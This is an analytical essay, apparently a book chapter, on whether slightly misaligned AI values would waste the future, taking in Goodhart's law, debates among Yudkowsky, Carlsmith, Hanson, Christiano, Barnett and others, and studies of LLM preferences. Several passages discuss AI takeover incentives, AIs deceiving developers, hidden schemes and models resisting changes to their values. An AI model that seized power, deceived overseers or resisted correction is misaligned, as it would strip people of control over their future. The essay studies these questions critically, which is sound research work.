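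| Strict negative utilitarianism | Extinction = AI > civilisation | Extinction > civilisation > AI |

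## Would slightly wrong values lose almost everything?

Fragility is the premise that a misaligned AI would build almost nothing worth having. This is easy to believe of a paperclip maximiser, because paperclips have little to do with anything people care about. But developers train AI systems on human writing and human approval, so a misaligned system may still share most of our values. To cover that case, the argument needs a stronger claim, called value fragility, that a future intensely optimised for values slightly different from ours would be worth little by our standards.

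### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky introduced the term in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality shape it.

The case begins with the number of things people value. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of things that seem good for their own sake. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, nobody could compress that list into a page of computer code, because many of its items have worthless versions that a simple definition would fail to exclude. This makes it hard to give an AI exactly the right values. It doesn't by itself show that mistakes would be disastrous, since a future that lacked one good thing out of fifty might still have the other forty-nine.

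Yudkowsky uses examples to argue that leaving out some values would spoil everything else. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, using all the matter it can reach. Another mind might seek the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose absence would leave the future almost worthless, but he doesn't claim this is true of every value.

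A superintelligence could recognise a mistake only by some standard, and endless repetition would count as a waste of the universe only by a standard that includes boredom. It would have reason to explore, since an agent that never looks for better options will miss them. But most goal-driven agents would search only for as long as the search was likely to be worthwhile, and would then repeat the best option they had found. Yudkowsky thinks the human taste for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of our evolution, and that an AI without it would have no reason to acquire it.

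This argument allows a valuable future to look unfamiliar. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand, and he thinks success would look something like that. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have it. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), he concluded that designers should have an AI learn human values in detail and refine them by reflection, rather than trust a simple goal or leave the AI's values to chance.

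In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to get much more than one value wrong. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people then invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up just as far from what its training rewarded, with preferences nobody could have predicted. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine machinery enclosing every star within ten thousand light years and harvesting its energy without making anyone happy. They guess that efficient thinking doesn't need consciousness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without pleasure or pain. An AI that began conscious might therefore remove its own consciousness. They put the chance that a superintelligence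 would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

The 2025 version relies less on value fragility, because values that far from ours could waste the future even if slightly wrong values were harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares return to the older claim when they consider an AI that does value happiness. It might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. They would regard that as a tragedy compared with a future of full and varied lives, though someone who cares only about pleasure would disagree.

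### Why similar goals come apart

The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to the law, a measure that tracks a goal well tends to become unreliable once people start optimising for the measure itself. The law covers several different mechanisms, and the mildest is fairly harmless. Suppose a firm hires by test score, and each score is the applicant's skill plus a random error that varies as much as skill does. If both follow a bell curve, applicants who score 4 points above average have skill only 2 points above average, on average. The top scorer is therefore probably less skilled than the score suggests, but the firm still does better by hiring that applicant than by hiring at random.

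Extremal Goodhart is more serious. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that it occurs when optimisation pushes into a range where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. Among ordinary people, taller people tend to be better at basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, so a coach who simply chose the tallest person would have ended up with a very poor player. This failure is hard to foresee because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

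How much harm the optimiser does depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how often very large ones occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this tail affects whether over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). If the firm's computer occasionally adds a thousand points to a score by mistake, the top scorer almost certainly benefited from the mistake and is probably of about average skill.

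Carlsmith presents the case for value fragility as follows. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people have faced so far. A superintelligence would search a vastly larger range of options, and the two sets may disagree so much over that range that the best option by one is no better than a random option by the other. A random arrangement of matter is almost certainly dull, so the result would be worth almost nothing.

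Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track through the middle of the network, where it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes, but then they split and end in towns on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers similarly agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. But Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious system would have everybody sing hymns forever inside giant jewelled cubes.

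As Carlsmith says, this is not an airtight argument, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

### An example with five goods

Suppose a civilisation has a budget of 1 to divide among five equally important goods. The best division gives each good 0.2. An AI that cares about only four of the goods gives each of those 0.25 and the fifth nothing.

If the value of the whole is the product of the five amounts, the best division is worth 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The AI's division is worth 0.25⁴ × 0, or 0, so all the value is lost even though the AI has four of the five goods exactly right, as in Yudkowsky's examples.

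Now suppose the value is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, so that each good contributes separately and its first units count most. The best division is worth 5 × √0.2, or about 2.24, and the AI's division is worth 4 × √0.25, or 2. The AI's division keeps about 89% of the value, even though the AI has made the same mistake.

The product also falls much less if the AI only partly neglects the fifth good. If the AI gives that good 1% of the budget and splits the rest evenly, each of the other four gets 0.2475. The product is then about 0.0000375, or roughly 12% of its maximum. Slightly larger shares preserve much more.

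| How the goods combine | Budget share of the fifth good | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0% |
| Product | 1% | 12% |
| Product | 5% | 50% |
| Product | 10% | 80% |
| Sum of square roots | 0 | 89% |

The percentages are the same whether the budget is a village's resources or a galaxy's. Fragility therefore depends on how the goods combine and on whether the AI neglects any of them completely. An AI that cares about only one of the five goods leaves about 45% of the value under the sum of square roots. One that wants only paperclips leaves nothing under either formula, so additive values limit the loss only if the AI shares some of them.

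Real values are probably a mixture. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, because friendship and discovery seem to lose most of their worth if nobody experiences them. Music looks more like a term in a sum, since a world without it would be poorer but could still be very good. This fits Yudkowsky's own statement that some omissions would be fatal and others would not. It also means that the number of fatal omissions matters a great deal, and nobody has a reliable way of counting them. (Humans could neglect a vital good too.)

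### What the formal results establish

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a more general version of the five-goods problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. If the robot reaches the best state for its goal, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal mentions.

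One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they optimise only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. A system can therefore appear successful for some time before it does harm.

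Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete goal eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that this holds only if a neglected attribute can fall low enough. For example, a world might have two goods, happiness and beauty, in amounts x and y that cannot be negative. True value is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that cares only about happiness drives beauty to zero and reaches a happiness of about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point with 3 of each, but slightly better than one with 2 of each. It is still about 64% of the best possible value, because beauty cannot fall below zero and the values of the two goods are added together.

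Neth's own condition is more plausible. If the world now contains some of a good that the goal omits, and any world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one, then fully optimising that goal must eventually make things worse than they are now. This shows that there would be a loss, but not how large it would be, which is what value fragility is about.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that giving the AI a complete list of goods doesn't remove the problem, because the AI may still trade the goods off at the wrong rate. They describe a restaurant AI that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on its exact trade-offs, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

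How much people lose depends on which combinations of goods are possible. Suppose people value amounts a and b of two goods at 2a + b, and the AI values them at a + 2b. If the only limit is that a + b cannot exceed 1, the AI produces only the second good, and people get half the value they could have had. If the limit is instead that a² + b² cannot exceed 1, producing more of one good means giving up increasing amounts of the other. The AI then produces some of each, and people get 80% of the value they could have had.

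Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate an AI's values must be to rule out catastrophe, which they define as optimisation that ends in the worst possible outcome by human standards. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it chooses that setting. In general, if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrongly rated outcome is enough for catastrophe, however many others the AI rates correctly.

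The risk is lower if people consider many outcomes perfect. To cause a catastrophe, an AI must then misjudge all of those outcomes and at least one more. If 200 of 1,000 possible outcomes are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 201. Errors in an AI's values therefore matter less under moral views on which many different futures are about as good as possible.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, no test of approximate agreement with human values can exclude every catastrophic set of values. However little disagreement the test permits, an AI could share human values except for a very narrow spike at the worst outcome, which makes it rate that outcome highest. The AI would still pass the test because the spike covers so little of the range of outcomes.

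By itself, this theorem gives little support to pessimism, because it proves that catastrophic values exist close to ours without showing that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say so, and they expect that under a strong test the most natural approximations to human values would be well aligned. Calculating the probability that training produces catastrophic values would require knowing which values training favours. It might be reasonable to guess that it favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

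Better models may not settle this question. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They argue that an informative model would need a world in which an AI can dismantle almost anything, and in which "human" and "harm" are not built-in labels. A model that rich may be too complicated to solve. The hypothesis also concerns only the limit of optimisation, so even if it were true, it would not establish how much optimisation is dangerous.

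### Does the argument prove too much?

If small differences in values become enormous under extreme optimisation, this should be true of differences between people as well as between people and machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with blissful experiences in a simulation, or with the same perfect experience repeated forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the universe. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each would then regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Someone who followed this reasoning to its conclusion would trust nobody else with the future, and would not trust their own future self either, since reading a moving book might change their values.

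Carlsmith doesn't think Yudkowsky holds this view. Anyone who rejects it must either weaken the general argument or add an empirical claim about people, such as that humans would come to agree if they learned more and thought for longer. People share bodies, brains and ways of growing up, which may be enough to keep their values similar. But nobody has shown that it is enough, and Carlsmith calls the claim convenient and so far undefended. If the claim is true, researchers would have to ask whether an AI trained on human culture might come to agree too.

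Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the related observation that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. Deleting boredom or consciousness removes only one item from a list of values, but it changes the values a lot. Someone who cares 5% less about novelty than average also has slightly different values, and few would expect that person's ideal future to be worthless. The five-goods example supports Grace's point, because a modest error in the weights loses only a modest amount of value even when the goods are multiplied together.

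The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published in September 2025 on the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. As Hanson reads it, the book argues that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want later, and that few possible minds contain joy or anything else of value. Hanson replies that human descendants will also change, through culture and natural selection, so if the reasoning is sound, they too will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He takes this as a sign that the reasoning is faulty. He doubts that joy is rare, that past training tells us nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence AI only at the start. He thinks they might have a long period in which to respond to what it does.

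Some people reply that AI may change much faster than our descendants. Hanson answers that culture also changes values quickly, and that what matters is how much happens to the creatures involved, not how many years pass. Others say human desires are much less pliable than an AI's. Hanson sees less of a difference, because culture makes humans very pliable too.

A commenter on Hanson's post offered a better reply, comparing values to a car engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to a good design will ruin it, but a competent engineer can still improve it. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise children or build machines that value it too, while values left to drift would probably stop including joy.

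This answers the charge that every change in values must be fatal, but it accounts less well for history. Nobody engineered most of the changes in human values over the last few thousand years, yet many people think the results are an improvement. Their approval is weak evidence, because they judge the changes by the values those changes produced. A medieval monk might have thought that the same changes had lost most of what mattered.

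Hanson's objection shows that defenders of Fragility can't just point out that AI values would differ from human ones, though it doesn't show that misaligned AI would make a good future. Defenders have to say how large a difference would lose almost everything and give evidence that AI systems will exceed it. The 2025 book's prediction that AI preferences will be thoroughly alien is a claim of this kind, and it depends much more on how training works than on Goodhart's law.

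### Wasting the future and seizing it

Writers often conflate the question of whether misaligned values would waste the future with the question of whether a misaligned AI would seize power. Value fragility bears mainly on the first question, because it concerns what an AI would do with the accessible resources once it had them. A misaligned AI might never try to get those resources, or might try and fail.

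A takeover doesn't require fragile values either. An AI that could take over with almost no risk, as in Carlsmith's reply to the sceptics, might do so even if a human-run world would give it 99% of what it wants. If its values were excellent, the future could still be quite good, although people would no longer control it.

Fragility can affect an AI's motive for a takeover when success is uncertain. Suppose an AI gives its own ideal future a value of 1 and a failed attempt a value of 0. If it values a future under human control at 0.99, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. If it values that future at only 0.05 because human values are so far from its own, a chance just over 5% is enough. People and AI may each see the other's ideal future as worthless, which gives both sides more reason to fight. But the AI's incentives don't show how much the resulting future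 would be worth to us.

### When fragility weakens

Less intense optimisation helps when an AI's values are close to ours. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the options it rates highest instead of always taking the best. Suppose a quantilizer chooses evenly from the top 1% of its possible actions, and one action in a million is a disaster that it mistakenly rates highly. Its chance of choosing a disaster is then at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a maximiser might choose one every time. Neth's simpler proposal is to optimise an imperfect goal until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better goal. This works only if people notice the decline in time and the AI lets them switch it off.

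Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that developers could wait for the warning signs, because training always leaves some gap between what they intend and what a system does, and nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will turn harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Competing developers might not keep to such a limit. It also wouldn't help if a system's values were far from ours, since even a paperclip maximiser that optimised weakly would produce very little that people want.

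Dividing power among several AIs with different values may also help, though less reliably than people tend to assume. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and another thumb-tacks, dividing power among them doesn't help, because the result is just a mix of the three. It helps more if each AI has most of our values and they have different gaps. In the earlier example, where value is the product of five goods, suppose half the budget goes to an AI that ignores the first good and half to one that ignores the fifth. Either AI alone would produce no value, but together they provide 0.125 of the first and fifth goods and 0.25 of each of the others, which preserves about 76% of the value.

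That result depends on the goods coming together in the same lives. If each AI takes its own galaxies and runs them alone, every galaxy lacks something essential and the total is zero again. If one galaxy endlessly repeats a single joy and another has variety without joy, no life in either is both varied and joyful. The outcome therefore depends on how the AIs live together as well as how many there are. Carlsmith adds that good values need the backing of agents powerful enough to protect them, which they would lack if every powerful agent were indifferent to them.

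Fragility also weakens if an AI's values include some concern for ours. In the five-goods example, a 5% share for the neglected good was enough to save half the value. An AI could also show concern by leaving people some resources to use as they like, which would save little on a linear view but most of the value on a bounded view that counts only the difference humanity makes. (Whether the AI's own projects might also have moral worth is a separate question.)

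Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope is misplaced. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another supplement to their book, they say an AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". This is a much stronger claim than saying its values will be imperfect. The distinction matters because we could lose everything if an AI doesn't care about us at all, but keep most of it if it cares a little.

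## Could an AI with values of its own still make a good future?

The fragility argument uses human values to measure how good an AI's future would be. MacAskill describes a prevailing approach that treats misaligned AI takeover and human extinction alike, as futures worth roughly zero. But a takeover would leave a universe full of active machines, rather than the empty one left by extinction without successors. The machines might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or their aims might partly overlap with ours.

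Anyone who calls such a future worthless must therefore assume that the AIs and their creations would have few experiences worth having, and that the AIs would aim at little else that matters. They must also say whose standard determines what matters. If an AI turned galaxies into paperclips and took great pleasure in every one, someone who counts only pleasure would rate that future very highly, while someone who cares about friendship and discovery would see it as an almost total waste.

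### Christiano's good successors

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building them. He said that more thought might lower this figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

Christiano asks whether some unaligned AIs would be much better than the average one. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9. A good successor must therefore achieve at least 90% of the value that aligned AI would, and an AI that achieves only 25% falls far short.

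Christiano thinks the answer depends much more on an AI's preferences than on its experience, because its preferences determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies. Suppose an AI wants as many of some device as possible, and the devices turn out to be conscious. Christiano doubts that this would produce a morally significant amount of good experience, since nobody would be designing the devices for it. He worries that compassionate people will confuse caring about how AIs fare with being happy about whatever AIs choose to do.

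Many people think of AIs as humanity's children and expect them to spread through space making strange art of their own. Christiano thinks it is just as realistic to compare them to companies and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Developers may also learn to make AIs that attract sympathy whether or not the AIs deserve it.

Still, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his first argument is based on the golden rule. He wants to help people in abject poverty and animals on factory farms, who can offer him little in return, because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens, and our relationship with an unaligned AI might resemble our relationship with them. We hold all the power because we got here first. If we use it to exclude every unaligned AI, we may run a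 serious risk of extinction, and a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control.

Christiano then describes a thought experiment, which he admits is implausible and would be a hopeless way to build an AI. People simulate Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They show the simulated people the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain another through a simulation run by somebody else. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

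Ruthless civilisations would accept a new world but wouldn't give up their own, so the simulators would test whether the simulated people would hand over control in the same position and be just as careful about who received it. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take about ten times the resources. The test also gives selfish people a reason to be generous, because they can't tell whether they are running the simulation or living in one, and if they are living in one, they would get out by being generous.

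The simulated people might guess what was happening and behave well only until they had control. One commenter thought that predicting an alien society well enough might be about as hard as alignment. Even if the test worked, the argument applies most clearly to minds that arose much as ours did. Christiano doubts that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, would affect a civilisation's moral value, but a language model comes from a very different process. So his argument suggests that good unaligned successors are possible, but not that any company is about to build one. He treats such a successor as a "Plan B" and would still choose aligned AI, which lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible.

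### Barnett's challenge to alignment

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is more hopeful about the AIs that developers would build by default. His argument concerns total utilitarianism, which counts a happy AI as much as an equally happy human. Alignment changes which preferences AIs have, but they would probably satisfy their preferences either way, so it isn't obvious that alignment would increase total welfare.

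Alignment would make the future more valuable if it made AIs more likely to be conscious. Barnett sees little reason to expect this, because aligned and unaligned AIs would go through similar pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of human data. An AI with a strange goal could also be happy. To Barnett, a person's desire for a luxury watch seems no worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either desire may please whoever has it.

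Barnett also doubts that humans are unusually keen to fill the universe with happy minds. If they were, that would be another reason to expect alignment to help. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. When people bring large numbers of conscious creatures into existence, it is mostly for food. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Any consciousness in the AIs that served them would be a by-product of the economy, just as it might be in an economy that AIs ran for themselves.

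Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work could be good or bad and is plausibly about neutral. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that it does harm above 30%. But he doesn't oppose the work. Aligned AIs would want to protect people alive today, so alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about them or about the survival of the human species.

### Value that somebody aims at

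Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that most value would come from agents who deliberately set out to create it. Suppose 99 of every 100 computers do ordinary work, each producing 1 unit of value as a side effect. The owner of the hundredth uses it to run the best lives anyone can design, which are worth 1,000 units. That single computer produces about 91% of the total value. The figures are only illustrative, but if they are even roughly right, a total utilitarian should largely ignore the rest of the economy and ask who would use resources this way.

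Greenblatt expects some humans to use their wealth altruistically. People may live for millions of years, become far more intelligent and reconsider what they care about, so their present habits are a poor guide to what they will do. Many of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. Altruists could also buy computing power cheaply from people who don't want it. If the owners of 90% of all wealth compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the other 10% may be enough to buy most of the computers.

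Barnett answered that selfish pleasure counts too, because an AI that gives itself an intensely happy experience adds as much to total happiness as one that creates another being to have that experience. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have no reason to multiply, so they would create far fewer happy minds than altruists would. He also expects current training to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world, not about their own experiences.

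He seems right that deliberate effort would produce most of the value, but that doesn't establish that humans would make more of the effort than AIs. For that, he relies on his expectation that thoughtful humans will largely come to agree with him after reflection and that AIs will do so less. He guesses that control by other humans would reduce the value of the future, by his standard, to between a fifth and a twentieth, and that control by unaligned AI would reduce it to between a twentieth and a hundredth. On those figures, human control is several times better, but both lose most of the possible value.

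Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, offered a toy model. There are a million possible sets of values, and humanity has a random thousand of them, including Shah's. An aligned AI gives each human set equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has a new random thousand, also weighted equally. Shah's values have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among them, so their expected weight is one in a million. By Shah's values, aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better in this model. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism, because we know that some humans are utilitarians.

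Barnett objected that each new human generation also draws a new set of values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah thinks future people will still have more in common with him than AIs will. A more serious problem is that the model treats every set of values as equally likely. The idea of creating good experiences is fairly simple, and Barnett thinks many kinds of conscious being might arrive at it. Shah replied that humans arrive at it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs may lack.

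Some of the disagreement was about what "unaligned" means. Barnett used the word for AIs that had received the usual training in helpful, humanlike behaviour but didn't fully share anybody's preferences, much as employees don't fully share their employer's. Shah suggested that if unaligned AIs turn out like that, people will have been "pretty successful with alignment". Barnett's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a good future from an AI that deceived its developers and took over.

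### By whose standard?

Barnett asked why Greenblatt would trust other humans to reflect on morality but not AIs, which might reach the same conclusions. Greenblatt answered that he would be happy with AIs that did. His standard is what he would think good after long and careful reflection, and a being's species matters to him only as evidence of whether it is likely to reach the same views.

Soares makes a similar defence of judging AIs by human values. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome minds far stranger than ours, but not a galaxy of paperclips. Concern for other minds comes from human brains but extends beyond humans, just as a citizen of one country can sincerely reject nationalism. This answers the charge that Fragility rests on prejudice against machines, but it doesn't establish Fragility, because people with broader sympathies might be satisfied by more kinds of AI civilisation.

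The standard also affects how much consciousness matters. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of happiness, and Barnett points out that on their view it may not matter whether an AI is conscious. A future in which an unconscious paperclip maximiser had all its preferences satisfied could then be very good.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for leaving moral questions to AIs, which could become wiser and more virtuous than people and more willing to act on an unwelcome moral discovery. If there are moral truths, such AIs would have the best chance of finding them. If there are none, they should seek a compromise among the views that humans would reach after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than 10% of the value of a future guided by the true morality, and that a future guided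 by neither would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise.

These guesses make handing over control look very attractive, but only if the AIs meet certain requirements. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden schemes, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company. The essay concedes that current AIs don't have consistent and stable preferences. An AI that seized power before anyone could check these things would fail the requirement of having no hidden schemes.

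### Would a misaligned AI be conscious?

Soares shares Yudkowsky's guess that efficient thinking doesn't need consciousness, and has argued elsewhere that human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of evolution. He imagines a time machine that keeps taking random actions and resetting the universe until one attempt fills it with paperclips. To an observer, the machine would seem to plan brilliantly and overcome every obstacle, but it wouldn't think or experience anything.

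Soares also warns against judging whether an AI is conscious by its behaviour. If what mattered morally about sneezing were that people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves afterwards, a dog might sneeze for the same biological reasons as a human and still have no such thought. An AI could likewise solve the problems humans solve without the processes that make humans conscious. He thinks there is about a 90% chance that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He expects consciousness to be more common among aliens, because they would have evolved too.

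Barnett draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are, consciousness probably arose at least twice. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, not by anything special to biology. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could do something similar.

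Neither case is strong. The time machine shows that powerful optimisation without consciousness is conceivable, but nobody can build one, and real AIs have to model the world and plan. Soares says he has only fragments of a theory of what makes humans conscious, and he doesn't set them out. The octopus evolved under many of the same pressures as we did, so it is weaker evidence about machines. Shah notes that an animal has to learn and act with a single brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. In AI training, a separate procedure adjusts the model after each error, and the model never receives the error signal as an input. Shah gave this idea roughly a 20% chance of being right.

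Barnett's hopes can come true only if consciousness comes with the general abilities that make an AI useful, training produces it as evolution did, and superintelligent AIs keep it when they redesign themselves. Their experiences must also be good on balance, which is far from certain, since fear and stress might be useful to an AI. Soares is right only if consciousness depends on a particular mechanism that capable AIs don't need and don't acquire by learning to imitate conscious people, and if they have no other reason to create minds that have it.

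### What would it want?

Much of the older writing about AI risk imagined AIs with arbitrary or alien goals, either because their designers specified the wrong thing or because a search through possible programs found a mind with a bizarre purpose. Today's models learn from human writing and approval, which gives them what *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. According to the paper, an AI has no needs of its own that could give rise to goals, because it would just stop if its electricity failed, without trying to restore the supply. But acquired preferences can still be powerful, and several groups have tried to measure them in models.

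Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders, then looked for a numerical value for each outcome that would explain the choices. These values fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic (A over B, B over C and C over A) for fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, the largest models chose the outcome they valued most more than 60% of the time.

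Larger models' values were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. This counts against the idea that an AI's values would be a random draw. Some of the shared values were reassuring, such as larger models' general dislike of gaining power by coercion, but others were not. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from curves the researchers fitted to many hypothetical choices, and the model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

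Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models' values are so orderly. They wrote better and worse versions of statements from the earlier study to make 100 "ladders" of seven steps, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose each step over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the step below. If it chooses the fourth step over some alternative 50% of the time but the fifth only 48%, it fails the test for that alternative.

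Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The lowest, 10.1%, came from a model that had only been pretrained, and the highest, 80.1%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They could recognise an improvement but didn't apply that judgement consistently elsewhere. Turning reasoning on raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%. Size predicted the pass rate less reliably, since with reasoning on, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model scored 74.3% and the full-sized one 58.6%.

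The test is deliberately harsh, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. On about 95% of the ladders, a statement's step still helped predict the model's choices. AI models also wrote the ladders and did much of the checking, although humans reviewed them. The tested models probably have real tendencies but no exact ranking. They were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, where Ajayi and colleagues suggest they may be faithfully reproducing human disagreement.

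Even when a model's decisions are consistent, it can be hard to tell what values lie behind them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports an attempt to infer values from choices in medical cases. Rewording the cases changed fewer than 9% of decisions by three leading models, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the same cases. But when they relabelled the values at stake, the full ranking of four values stayed the same for only 2 of 12 models.

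Together, these studies suggest that a pure paperclip maximiser is a poor model of current systems. They are much weaker evidence that such systems would make a good future. A model's preferences about parrots and property rights are a poor guide to what it would do with a galaxy, because aims that agree in ordinary cases could diverge in extreme ones (extremal Goodhart).

### Would those values last?

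An AI that controlled the future would have time to reflect on its values and the means to change them. The nearest thing to a test of this is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), in which models repeatedly rewrote the instructions guiding their behaviour. Over 54 runs, three values appeared in every model's instructions. Safety was not among them, because Claude models treated it as a practical guardrail rather than a value. GPT-4o kept the shared vocabulary through more than 100 rounds, although a blind judge couldn't tell its successive changes apart. This is evidence that the wording is stable, but the models were editing instructions, not their own networks, and stable stated values don't guarantee matching behaviour.

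Reflection might also resolve the inconsistencies that Ajayi and colleagues found, but nobody knows in which direction. A model with conflicting preferences about personal freedom and other goods could end up favoring either. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. If that tendency persists, it would preserve an AI's bad values as well as its good ones.

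Great power would also put an AI in a situation unlike any in its training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that training gives a model a range of tendencies rather than one fixed set of values, and that the context and the model's reasoning determine which tendencies appear. If so, tests of a public chatbot cover only a small part of that range and may miss the tendencies that would matter after a takeover.

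An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, starts from the view that current models are kinder and more honest than most people, because developers reward those traits. But a takeover would be a sign that training had failed. Suppose 80% of the AIs that training could produce have good aims and 20% have bad ones. If 5% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones would seize power given the chance, only half of the AIs that seize power would have good aims.

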